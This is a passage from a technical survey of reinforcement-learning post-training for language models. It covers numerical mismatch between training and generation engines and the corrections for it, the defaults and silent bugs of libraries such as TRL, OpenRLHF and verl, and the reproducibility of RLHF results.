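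The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of the many subnetworks ("experts") in a layer. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model selects. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two engines at 6,000 positions in generated text. The log-probabilities of likely next tokens differed by more than 0.5 in 0.003% of cases in an ordinary model and in 9.87% of cases in a mixture-of-experts model, where the largest difference was above 10.

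The engines selected the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8% of positions. Even at those positions, the differences were about three times as spread out as in the ordinary model. Routing therefore makes the mismatch much worse but doesn't account for all of it. Some of the remainder, however, may arise because the engines routed earlier tokens differently.

### What the gap does to PPO's ratio

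The log-probability gap for a token is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where both probabilities come from the same weights, one calculated by the training engine and the other by the generation engine. If PPO takes its old probabilities from the generation engine, its ratio becomes

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = \frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\; e^{\delta_t}$$

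The fraction on the right is the actual change in the policy. Before the first update it equals 1, so the whole ratio is $e^{\delta_t}$. If $\delta_t$ is just over 0.18, the ratio exceeds the usual clipping limit of 1.2, so clipping can remove the gradient from a token with a positive advantage before any weight has changed, as can also happen with dropout.

Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a small example. A model was trained to write the shortest possible answer, which it should learn to do within a few steps. At a learning rate of 0.000001, it failed to learn when the generation engine used BF16 and the training calculations used the more precise 32-bit format. It learned when both used 32 bits and also when both used BF16, so matching the engines mattered more here than making one of them precise. According to a summary shared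 by Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, PPO's rule wrongly clipped about 18% of tokens early in training, and removing either the mismatch or the clipping restored learning.

### VeXact: training without the gap

To isolate the mismatch from other causes of collapse, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a generation engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the training engine, and the kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size.

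The main test used REINFORCE, which is simpler than PPO, makes one update per batch and has no clipping. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters was trained on mathematics problems, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. The validation problems came from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

| Generation engine | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline that began after step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
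| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

An ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact. The 30-billion-parameter comparison used one random seed per engine, so that result alone could partly reflect luck, but the smaller model gave the same result with GRPO over three seeds. This is strong evidence that mismatch can cause training to collapse in these settings.

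#### Two sources for the old probabilities

GRPO and PPO divide each token's new probability by its old one. Software can recompute the old probability with the training engine or reuse the value that the generation engine recorded. Both choices failed in the GRPO experiment. With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and was close to zero after step 1,665. With reused probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. VeXact kept it around 0.93.

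Recomputing the token probabilities with the training engine makes the ratio equal 1 before the first update, even when the two engines disagree. The formula then treats the tokens as samples from the training engine's distribution, although the generation engine chose them. If the generation engine picks a token 30% of the time and the training engine gives it a probability of 20%, that token appears in the data too often and nothing corrects for it. In the VeXact study, this mismatch distorted the updates differently for tokens with positive and negative advantages.

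Reusing the recorded probabilities correctly accounts for how the tokens were sampled, but the update still follows the training engine's gradient. A change that makes a token more likely in that engine may not do so in the generation engine. To test this, the researchers took tokens from the first ten steps of a run with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and recalculated their probabilities after the updates. The probability had moved in the wrong direction, given the sign of the token's advantage, for 17.3% of the tokens, compared with none when using VeXact. The zero is surprising because tokens share weights, so an update for one can normally push another the wrong way. The test is worth repeating on other models and later in training.

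#### Why the average KL can look normal

A researcher watching the KL divergence might miss the fault. When the training engine recomputes the probabilities, the usual estimate compares that engine with itself before and after an update, so it doesn't measure the gap between engines. This estimate stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Averaging can also hide problems, because a gap of +0.5 on one token cancels one of −0.5 on another.

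It is safer to compare the two engines' log-probabilities directly and record both the average and the largest absolute gap in each batch. In one of the study's runs, the average gap was small, but the largest was near 1, which changes a probability ratio by a factor of about 2.7.

### How small errors accumulate

Random rounding errors might be expected to cancel over thousands of tokens. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain why they may not. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the training engine's log-probability for the token, and let $R$ be the reward. The average update, over tokens from the generation engine, splits into two parts:

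$$\mathbb{E}[R\,g_t] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R]\;\mathbb{E}[g_t]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(R,\,g_t)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The signal depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The drift would be zero if the engines matched, because $\mathbb{E}[g_t]$ would be zero. When they don't match and the average reward is positive, the drift pulls the training engine's probabilities towards the generation engine's.

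Suppose the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the generation engine always adds 0.1 to it. Even if every answer earns the same reward, training moves the token towards 0.6. The software then copies the new weights to the generation engine, which adds 0.1 again, and the target becomes 0.7. SFT on another model's answers doesn't have this problem because those answers stay fixed.

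Marek and Ryabinin tested this by adding a fixed random offset to the generation engine's weights. With an existing correction method, training collapsed sooner as the offset grew, at about step 160, then 80, then 20. A mild mismatch might therefore cause visible damage only in a long run. In their experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, training did not collapse within 800 steps, even with an 8-bit generation engine and no correction.

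This differs from the VeXact result, where a model from the same family declined after step 280, but the two setups were very different. Marek and Ryabinin used short texts, while the VeXact run allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens. Stable training on short texts is therefore weak evidence that training with long answers will be stable.

### Is it an optimisation problem?

*Beyond Precision*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, proposed a different account in February 2026. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In the smaller model, validation accuracy collapsed at about step 300, just as the gap between the engines grew. The gradients had also become larger, which they interpret as growing noise. When they cut the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001, the gap stayed small for much longer.

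They conclude that the mismatch is more than fixed rounding error, and that noisy updates move the weights into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects. A lower learning rate helps because halving it roughly halves the progress per step but cuts the damage from noise to about a quarter.

Their schedule uses answer length as a warning. Average length roughly tripled around step 100 in both models, and their mathematical bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the length. They wait about 1.8 times the number of steps before this surge, then halve the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented the collapse, but 250 only delayed it. The 1.8 figure comes from just two models, so other researchers should treat it as a starting point.

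Zhang and colleagues also tested FP16, a popular remedy that has finer steps than BF16 but covers a narrower range of values. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had recommended it in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, calling BF16 rounding the root cause of the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues' model still collapsed with FP16, but their schedule stabilised it.

#### Where the accounts conflict

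Mismatch and collapse appear together in both accounts, but the two differ on what has to change. The VeXact results suggest that removing the mismatch is enough, while Zhang and colleagues treat it largely as a product of unstable optimisation. Zhang and colleagues had no matched engine, so they can't show that the gradients would have become noisy without the mismatch, and the VeXact study didn't test their schedule.

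To settle whether the collapse requires a mismatch between the engines, researchers could train Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model with matched engines and the original constant learning rate, using several seeds and continuing well past step 300. A collapse would mean that optimisation can fail without a mismatch. If training stayed stable, the mismatch would be a necessary cause, and the lower learning rate would probably work by slowing the mismatch's effects.

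A test that needs less compute could use saved weights from a stable VeXact run. Researchers could load each saved version into an ordinary pair of engines and measure the gap between them. If the gap grew over the run even though training hadn't collapsed, the weights themselves would be making the engines more sensitive to rounding, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

The learning rate can also be too low. In Hugging Face's test with mismatched precision, raising it from 0.000001 to 0.00001 made the model learn. The run at the lower rate had stalled from the start, whereas Zhang and colleagues' runs improved and then collapsed. Neither result gives a general rule for setting the learning rate.

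### Corrections and what they cost

| Method | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Multiplies a token's update by $e^{\delta_t}$, the ratio of the two engines' probabilities | A few very large weights can dominate an update |
| Truncated importance sampling | Does the same but caps the weight, often at 2 | The cap brings back some of the bias |
| Rejection | Drops tokens or whole answers with a large gap | Loses data, and the threshold needs tuning |
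| Score centering | Subtracts the drift from each update | Needs the generation engine's probabilities for about 128 tokens at each position |
| Batch-invariant computation | Makes sums independent of batch size | Slower generation, and training must use matching kernels |

Importance sampling for a whole answer multiplies the weights of all its tokens. If 1,000 tokens each have a gap of 0.01 in the same direction, the answer's weight is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Most software therefore weights tokens separately and caps the result, or rejects answers whose total gap is too large. In the VeXact study, capping token weights and also rejecting outlying answers gave results close to those of the matched engine. The researchers could check this only because they had that engine, and they describe choosing thresholds without it as largely ad hoc.

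A single cap treats confident and uncertain tokens differently. Yu and colleagues write the weight as

$$e^{\delta_t} = p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the training engine's probability for the token and $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the engines in log-odds. The typical size of $\varepsilon_t$ hardly depends on $p_t$, but its effect does. With $\varepsilon_t = 1$, the weight is 2.55 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. A cap of 2 changes only the first, although the engines disagree equally about both. Their method, calibrated importance sampling, caps the weight at $1+\lambda(1-p_t)$, with $\lambda = 2.3$ by default, so the limit becomes tighter as confidence rises.

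Yu and colleagues tested their correction method on three mixture-of-experts models with three seeds each. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 34.8%, 37.2% and 69.9%, compared with 31.0%, 35.8% and 68.3% without correction. Their method had the highest average on every model, but the best of the nine alternatives was always within 0.7 points, so the order among the leading methods is uncertain. Switching to FP16 gained less than 0.3 points on any model. Even without correction, every model finished above its starting point, so these experiments provide little evidence about which method best prevents a collapse.

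The "score" in score centering is the statistical term for the gradient of a log-probability, not the reward model's score. In Marek and Ryabinin's tests, score centering increased running time by less than 1%. With an 8-bit generation engine and a 4-bit cache, the 30-billion-parameter model reached 30% training accuracy with score centering and 12% with truncated importance sampling. Every other method ended below 5%. They chose this unusually severe rounding to make differences appear quickly.

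Old rollouts need separate treatment. In the same study, PPO's clipping worked on old rollouts but failed with numerical mismatch. Score centering worked best on old rollouts when combined with importance sampling. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) also reports that score centering can perform worse as rollouts age.

*Sampler Replay* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method that saves the generation engine's internal values and inserts them into the training engine's calculation. Users receive answers from the generation engine, so this makes the gradient fit the model they will use. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a version that also gave less weight to tokens with large internal differences solved 55.9% of validation puzzles, compared with 45.6% for score centering. On a 30-billion-parameter model, both methods reached the same reward, but score centering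 reached it sooner. Adding truncated importance sampling to score centering slowed learning in several of the paper's tests, so combining corrections doesn't always help.

#### The price of an exact match

Batch-invariant kernels removed all variation from Thinking Machines' 1,000 answers about Feynman. In a speed test with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. The batch-invariant versions thus took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long, although the developers had done little to optimise the code. Since generation is often the longest stage of a training step, this would noticeably slow the whole run.

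These kernels make generation repeatable, but the generation engine's probabilities match the training engine's only if both do the same arithmetic. Splitting a model over a different number of GPUs can change the sums again, and *Router Drift Control* (2026) cites work on kernels that avoid this. Even when the engines match exactly, rollouts can still come from an older version of the policy.

For routine training, correcting the mismatch with importance sampling may be enough. In a reinforcement learning experiment by Thinking Machines, training went smoothly both when the engines matched exactly and when ordinary engines were used with importance sampling, but collapsed when the mismatch was left uncorrected. Matching the engines is most useful for diagnosis. If a failing run recovers when the engines match, the researcher can stop looking for the fault in the reward model.

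### What is known about preference-based training

Nearly all these experiments used verifiable rewards, and the rest computed the reward with a simple formula, such as the length of the answer. No published study appears to have measured how the mismatch affects training with a reward model learned from human preferences. The mismatch arises before the answer is scored, so it must also occur in RLHF, but it could do more or less damage there.

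Some features of RLHF should reduce the effect of this mismatch. Chatbot answers are usually much shorter than chains of mathematical reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the gradient error is about 270 times smaller for a 500-token answer than for one of 8,192 tokens, the limit in their experiments. Classic PPO also subtracts the value model's prediction from the reward. Marek and Ryabinin note that a perfect prediction would cancel the drift on average, though real value models are far from perfect. The KL penalty, which Zhang and colleagues did not use in their runs, may also help.

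The gap can also change the reward through the KL penalty. This happens when the software takes the policy's log-probabilities from the generation engine and the reference model's from the training engine. If the gap averages 0.01 per token in one direction, it adds up to 5 over 500 tokens. At $\beta = 0.05$, this changes the reward by 0.25 before training has changed the policy. Calculating both sets of log-probabilities with the same engine avoids this error.

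A direct test would be to run PPO twice with the same reward model and preference data, once with ordinary engines and once with matched ones, and have people compare the results. The reward model's score wouldn't be enough, because the policy may over-optimise it. Groups that already train with RLHF could start with less work by saving the generation engine's log-probabilities and reporting their average and largest differences from the training engine's alongside their results.

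## Shared training libraries

Researchers can save the log-probabilities of both engines only if their training software exposes them. Many now start from a shared library instead of writing that software themselves. This gives them tested code, but it also includes many choices made by other people.

### How reference code became available

In 2019, OpenAI published the code for its GPT-2 experiments, so other groups could look up details missing from the paper. The code needed an old version of TensorFlow, and OpenAI had tested it only with the smallest GPT-2 model. The TRL library, now maintained by Hugging Face, soon made PPO available for other models in Hugging Face's format. An early example in Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews in about two hours on one GPU, with a sentiment classifier providing the reward.

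Later projects each removed a different obstacle. CarperAI's trlX extended RLHF to models too large for one GPU. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat ran SFT, reward modelling and PPO from one script. OpenRLHF added a fast generation engine and a standard way to spread the models over many machines. With verl, whose developers credit DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF as inspirations, researchers could change the algorithm without rewriting the communication between models. The Allen Institute for AI published the code for Tulu 3 in open-instruct, along with the data and settings, so others could rerun the complete recipe. According to Hugging Face, open-instruct can also recover when a generation engine crashes partway through a rollout.

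### What the researcher still supplies

The example script in *GRPO Trainer*, part of Hugging Face's TRL documentation, is about ten lines long. It specifies a model with 500 million parameters, a dataset of mathematics problems and a reward function, and training takes about a day on eight GPUs. All other settings are defaults, including eight answers per prompt, a limit of 256 tokens per answer and no evaluation during training.

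| Part | What a library usually provides | What the researcher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Loading, tokenising and batching | Prompts, and preference pairs with people's labels |
| Reward | Code to train a reward model or call a function | The labels or the function, and a check that high scores mean good answers |
| Settings | Default values | Values that suit the model, the task and the scale of the rewards |
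| Evaluation | Logs of reward, answer length and KL divergence | Prompts kept out of training, and independent judges |

PPO needs more preparation. With Hugging Face's current *PPO Trainer*, the user passes in a policy, a trained reward model, a value model and a dataset, and the software copies the policy to make the reference model. According to OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, users can get scores from a reward model, a separate server or a short Python function. The server helps when the reward model is too large to share GPUs with the policy, but the user still has to train or find that model.

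Some defaults suit only the experiment they came from. TRL's PPO code follows Huang and colleagues' work on Reddit summaries and has the same limit of 53 tokens per answer. A researcher who trains a chatbot without changing this limit will get answers that break off after two or three sentences.

Huang and colleagues gave every unfinished summary (one without an end token) a score of −1, while TRL subtracts a user-chosen penalty from the summary's score. With a penalty of 1, an unfinished summary that scored 2.87 would still get 1.87, so a good unfinished summary could score higher than a mediocre complete one. Hugging Face recommends using the penalty but leaves it off by default.

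### TRL 1.0

*TRL v1.0* (2026) announced the first major release of Hugging Face's TRL library in March 2026. TRL then had more than 75 training methods and about 3 million downloads a month. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a library, because automated systems often reinstall the same package. In Hugging Face's comparison of libraries, torchtune had about 371,000 downloads a month although its last release was 11 months old. LLaMA-Factory had nearly four times as many GitHub stars as TRL but only 26,000 downloads.

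The libraries that depend on TRL are better evidence of its importance. Unsloth and Axolotl, which have thousands of users between them, build directly on its code. If TRL's developers rename a setting or change a default, they can break software that other people maintain.

Hugging Face therefore divided TRL into two parts. The stable part follows semantic versioning, a convention under which only a new major version may break existing programs. It includes SFT, DPO, reward modelling, GRPO and RLOO. RLOO is similar to GRPO and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Changes to the experimental part can break existing programs in any release. A method can move to the stable part if enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it, so its inclusion is little evidence of how well it trains models.

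#### Why the developers duplicate code

Hugging Face argues that the usual software practice of putting shared behaviour in one place works badly for post-training, because the parts that methods have in common keep changing. A library following that practice might define a general "preference trainer" and build DPO and similar methods on top of it.

Its main example is the reward model. Under PPO, a learned reward model seemed essential. DPO then trained the policy without one. With RLVR, rewards became important again, but they often came from verifiers, which can be ordinary functions with no weights. A library that had required a learned reward model for every method would have needed redesigning twice.

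TRL's developers now write each method separately and accept duplicated code. In many places, the code for RLOO and GRPO is the same almost line for line. DPO and KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, each have their own code for preparing data. Researchers can therefore read and change one method without tracing its behaviour through several files. But developers must copy each bug fix into every copy of the code, and if they miss one, two methods that should differ only in their algorithm will also differ in a bug.

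Hugging Face also describes an abstraction that failed. The developers introduced a general "Judge" to cover the different ways of evaluating a model's answers, but hardly anyone used it because it didn't match how people ran evaluations. It remains in the code mostly as a leftover. Hugging Face now thinks separate pieces of evaluation code would have served users better.

The history of reward models is a good reason not to design a library around one kind of reward, but a weaker reason to avoid all shared structure. OpenRLHF's developers chose shared structure and run every reinforcement learning algorithm through one pipeline, which accepts both learned and programmed rewards. This design has coped with the change from reward models to verifiers, but updates have still broken users' commands. Version 0.10.2 reorganised the names of the settings, and commands that use old names such as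 `--pretrain` no longer run.

#### PPO is now experimental

The announcement's list of stable trainers omits PPO, the algorithm TRL began with. The library's main documentation page, Hugging Face's *TRL*, also marks PPO as experimental, and users now import it from `trl.experimental.ppo`. The page lists fast generation with vLLM for GRPO and RLOO but not for PPO. Anyone who runs the classic RLHF pipeline in TRL should therefore record the exact version and expect slower generation than with the GRPO trainer.

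TRL's PPO code has at least passed a basic test. Hugging Face used it to train a policy with the 1-billion-parameter SFT and reward models that Huang and colleagues had published. GPT-4o mini preferred the policy's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model's. This shows that the code can work, but the result is for a single policy, and two of Huang and colleagues' four policies of this size failed.

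Hugging Face also advises users to check that the total reward keeps rising. Those two failed policies would have passed this check, since they earned more reward than the successful ones. A better way to notice such a failure is to read the sample answers that the PPO trainer prints by default.

Replacing the old PPO trainer also removed `step`, a function that could update a model from people's ratings while the model was in use. In *What's the correct way to do thumbs up/down style training?*, a user on Hugging Face's forum describes a program that called `step` after each answer with the prompt, the answer and a positive or negative rating. The replacement had no equivalent, and the current documentation doesn't list one. The new trainer expects a dataset and a reward model at the start, so people's ratings can reach the policy only through a reward model or new code.

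### Defaults that differ

Two researchers who choose the same algorithm in different libraries can run different experiments. The values below come from the mid-2026 documentation of TRL and OpenRLHF.

| Setting | TRL | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient in PPO | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| KL coefficient in GRPO | 0 | 0.01 |
| $\lambda$ in PPO's advantage estimate | 0.95 | 1 |
| Clipping limit for the value model | 0.2 | 0.5 |
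| Correction for training-inference mismatch | On for GRPO with vLLM | Off |

By default, TRL's GRPO trainer doesn't load a reference model, so it applies no KL penalty. Hugging Face chose this default because several studies of reasoning training found the penalty unnecessary. Those studies mostly used programmed rewards, but RLHF uses a learned reward model, which is unreliable on unfamiliar text. Researchers who use GRPO for RLHF should therefore probably turn the penalty back on.

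The difference in $\lambda$ also affects training. At 0.95, a prediction error 20 tokens ahead gets about 36% of its full weight in the current token's advantage. At 1, all later errors count in full and the value model's later predictions cancel out, so the advantage is the reward still to come minus the current prediction. This reduces bias from a poor value model but makes the updates noisier.

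Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, examined 50 repositories (public collections of code) for training and evaluating language models and agents. They report that TRL, verl and OpenRLHF have different defaults for whether to discard groups of answers that all earn the same reward, whether the upper and lower clipping limits can differ, and how to average the loss. Their claim about averaging needs a correction, because verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* and TRL's documentation both give averaging over tokens as the default.

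#### One name for several losses

Masters and colleagues count five incompatible variants of GRPO in one TRL configuration file and argue that "we trained with GRPO" no longer identifies an experiment. By June 2026, TRL's documentation listed eight types of loss. For most of them, users can also choose whether to calculate probability ratios for each token or for each whole answer.

Other libraries also have settings that share a method's name but differ from the published method. The default GRPO settings in AReaL, a library from Ant Group, omit the original method's division by answer length. TRL's "dapo" setting changes only how the loss is averaged, which is one of the DAPO method's five parts. A 2025 version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists another part, dynamic sampling, as unsupported. Dynamic sampling replaces prompts whose answers all earn the same reward with more informative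 ones.

#### Averaging over answers or tokens

GRPO calculates a loss for every token and then has to combine these values into one number. The objective for a token is roughly its probability ratio times its advantage. Let $G$ be the number of answers, $n_i$ the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $S_i$ the sum of the objective over those tokens. The two usual averages are

$$L_{\text{answer}}=-\frac{1}{G}\Big(\frac{S_1}{n_1}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{n_G}\Big), \qquad L_{\text{token}}=-\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{n_1+\dots+n_G}$$

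The first option averages the token losses within each answer and then across answers, as in the original GRPO. The second sums the losses over all tokens and divides by the number of tokens. A third divides the same sum by a constant, usually $G$ times the maximum answer length.

Suppose the policy writes two answers to a question. The good answer has 10 tokens and an advantage of +1, and the rambling one has 90 tokens and an advantage of −1.

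| Method | Weight of each token in the 10-token answer | Weight of each token in the 90-token answer | Long answer's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per answer | 0.050 | 0.0056 | 50% |
| Average per token | 0.010 | 0.010 | 90% |
| Divide by a constant (maximum length 256) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 90% |

Averaging per answer gives both answers equal influence, but training discourages each token of the rambling answer only weakly. If the bad answer had been 10 tokens long, training would have discouraged each token nine times as strongly. Over many updates, the policy can therefore drift towards longer bad answers and shorter good ones. For this reason, Hugging Face doesn't recommend this option.

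Averaging per token gives tokens in both answers the same weight, but that weight still depends on what else is in the batch. If both answers had 10 tokens, each token would have a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.01. Dividing by a constant keeps the weight at 0.002 in both cases.

If this averaging setting makes a policy's answers grow longer, a researcher may wrongly suspect the annotators or the reward model. Masters and colleagues cite gains of 7.3 and 15.7 points on a mathematics test from changing the averaging alone, but those gains come from comparisons with models that other groups trained, so differences in data or other settings may account for part of them.

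The number of GPUs can also change the average. TRL's "bnpo" option averages over the tokens in each GPU's share of the batch, whereas "dapo" averages over the tokens on all GPUs. *Loss Types*, from the SWIFT training library, describes the same distinction. With "bnpo", the two answers above are averaged per token if they are on one GPU, but per answer if each is on its own GPU. The same configuration file can therefore train with a different loss on a machine with more GPUs.

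### Failures that don't stop the run

Lambert warns in *Lecture 4* that the hardest bugs in this work are silent implementation mistakes. Examples include counting the prompt's tokens in the loss, attaching the reward to the wrong token, and training on padding. A widely used library makes such mistakes less likely because many people read and test the code, but any mistake that remains affects everyone who uses that version.

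Masters and colleagues collected several examples from public bug reports:

- In verl, rollouts came back as empty text while training continued.
- In OpenRLHF, the reward curves from vLLM versions 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 diverged even with the same random seed.
- In verl, the training software added a pair of empty "thinking" tags to a model's earlier replies, which the generation engine had never seen. In conversations of about 40,000 tokens, this moved the boundaries of the model's replies by tens of tokens, so training applied to some of the wrong text. Six users reproduced the fault.

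These reports show that the failures happened but not how often. The first failure would be easy to miss in RLHF because a reward model scores any text, even an empty answer, so training would still produce a reward curve. With GRPO, a group of empty answers would normally all get the same score, which makes every advantage in the group zero. TRL logs the average answer length and the share of groups with identical rewards, and either would reveal the problem quickly.

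The change between vLLM versions is harder to guard against because the researcher's own code and settings stay the same. verl's developers tell users to avoid all 0.7 versions of vLLM because of bugs that can exhaust memory or cause other errors. They also note which version of verl each published training recipe needs, often down to a specific commit. Researchers should record the version of the generation engine in the same way.

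#### Rewards that fail to arrive

If a reward server times out, the software has to handle the missing score. One of verl's reward components records it as zero. TRL leaves it out when adding up the rewards from several functions, which has the same effect. In OpenRLHF, an error on a remote reward server can leave the answer with no reward value.

A false zero also affects the other answers in its group. Suppose two correct answers earn 1 and two wrong ones earn 0, so their GRPO advantages should be +1 and −1. If the score for one correct answer fails to arrive and the software records 0, the advantages become +1.73 for the remaining correct answer and −0.58 for the other three. Training then discourages one correct answer and reinforces the other more strongly than it should.

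With a learned reward model, the size of the error depends on the scale of the scores. If good answers score around −2 and bad ones around −4, a failed answer given a zero ranks highest in the group.

None of the 50 repositories reported the number of failed, errored or skipped rollouts next to the main result. TRL, verl and OpenRLHF each received a 2 on a scale from 0 (all failures are visible) to 3 (worst). Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "rollout card" containing the rollouts, the rules that turned them into a score, and a list of everything those rules left out. When they applied different scoring rules to the same saved outputs, reported scores changed by up to 20.9 percentage points.

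Their tests covered agents and benchmark answers, so the value of these cards for RLHF training runs is untested. The records would at least show what a reward curve can't, such as whether a policy improved or its failed answers were left out of the average.

Libraries could also detect more problems automatically. OpenRLHF already warns users who combine a KL estimate with the wrong kind of penalty. Hugging Face plans to add warnings to TRL for cases such as nearly identical rewards within a group or a large share of clipped updates. Such checks would catch faults that produce a recognisable numerical pattern, but not a reward model that has learned the wrong preference.

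### Simple code, scale and managed services

Hugging Face's announcement compares TRL with eight alternatives in a table, where some of the ratings are judgments by TRL's developers. The table gives OpenRLHF the top rating for adapter training, but OpenRLHF's guide states that its main reinforcement learning setup, with Ray and vLLM, doesn't support LoRA adapters. A group that chose OpenRLHF to run PPO with adapters on a small machine might discover this only after installing it.

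| Option | Main advantage | Main limitation | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Runs on one GPU with standard software | PPO is experimental, and the main GRPO trainer alternates generation and training | Students and small groups, especially for DPO and reward models |
| OpenRLHF | Supports PPO and fast generation on many GPUs | Requires Ray, and its main setup has no adapter training | Groups with a cluster that study the classic pipeline |
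| verl | Handles models with up to 671 billion parameters | Takes the most work to set up, in Hugging Face's judgment | Teams with engineers and large models |
| open-instruct | Comes with a complete published recipe | Follows one institute's models and methods | Researchers who want to change one stage of Tulu 3 |
| Tinker | Leaves the GPUs to the company that runs it | Trains only adapters and has no ready-made training methods | Researchers with a new algorithm but no cluster |

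Libraries built for larger training runs usually add more layers of software, which makes faults harder to trace. Hugging Face concludes in its survey of 16 libraries that Ray, a distributed computing framework, can be worth its complexity for runs of several days on 64 or more GPUs. Ordinary Python is often easier to debug on a small, fixed set of machines. A group testing a new reward model loss gains little from a system designed for hundreds of GPUs.

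With Tinker, a managed service from Thinking Machines, researchers write the training loop, including the loss and the order of the steps, and the service runs the calculations on its own GPUs. This gives them more control over the algorithm than a ready-made trainer does. But the company controls the hardware and the generation engine, so researchers can't freely swap in matched kernels or keep the same engine version for years. A managed service is therefore a poor choice for studying training-inference mismatch, though it may suit a comparison of two reward models with the same adapter settings.

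Researchers no longer have to choose permanently between a managed service and their own machines. In August 2026, the verl project released VeRL-Tinker, which runs training loops written for the managed service Tinker on GPUs that the user controls. A group could develop a method on Tinker, then repeat the final runs on its own machines and record every software version. Differences between the two sets of results would suggest that the method depends on the underlying software.

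## Comparing methods and reproducing results

An RLHF result that holds when the software changes may not hold with different annotators, another random seed or a larger model. Researchers who call a result reproducible may therefore mean different things.

| Aim | What it needs in RLHF | What usually blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same experiment | Code, labels, starting models, seeds and exact software versions | Private labels, closed models, retired judge models |
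| Rebuild it from the description | Every setting that matters, and the labels or the instructions for collecting them | Missing details, private labels |
| Find the same effect with new people or models | A precise claim and enough training runs | Cost |

Rerunning the code shows that the published numbers came from it, but repeats any bug. For example, rerunning OpenAI's 2019 experiment with its two flipped signs would produce explicit text again. Rebuilding an experiment is a better check because a second team is unlikely to make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's Reddit summariser, although they needed OpenAI's old code to fill gaps in the paper.

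A group that lacks the original labels can hire its own annotators. If its result then differs, it can't tell whether the annotators or the code caused the difference. The new experiment can still show whether the effect generalizes, which is often more useful to know.

Closed models make results hard to reproduce even for groups that have all the labels. Four of AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated annotators ran on Davinci003, which OpenAI shut down in January 2024, so nobody can run the full set of annotators again. A closed model that is still available may also give different outputs for the same input. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports sending the same request to a hosted model 50 times with a fixed seed. The first three replies contained three different programs, and only 18 of the 50 programs were fully correct.

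### Variation between training runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that several widely cited improvements on Atari games vanished or reversed once they accounted for statistical uncertainty.

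Results sometimes vary less between runs when reinforcement learning is applied to language models, possibly because training starts from a competent model. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated its main reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with three seeds. The standard deviation between runs was at most about 0.5 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

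*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a much worse case, in which scores varied more between repeated runs of one training recipe than between the different recipes being compared. The repeated runs fine-tuned the same model with the same data and settings, and the seed changed only the adapter's initial weights and the order of the examples. The researchers had assumed that running a recipe twice would give the same score.

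Nobody appears to have counted how many random seeds recent RLHF papers use. Among the 2026 studies of training-inference mismatch, Yu and colleagues used three seeds per method, and the largest VeXact comparison used one. Wolf and colleagues used eight seeds, an unusually large number, in their study of repeated RLHF rounds.

### How precise is a win rate?

Even two policies that are already trained can be hard to tell apart. AlpacaFarm evaluates each model on 805 instructions. If a model wins about half of its comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is

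$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{805}}\approx 0.018,$$

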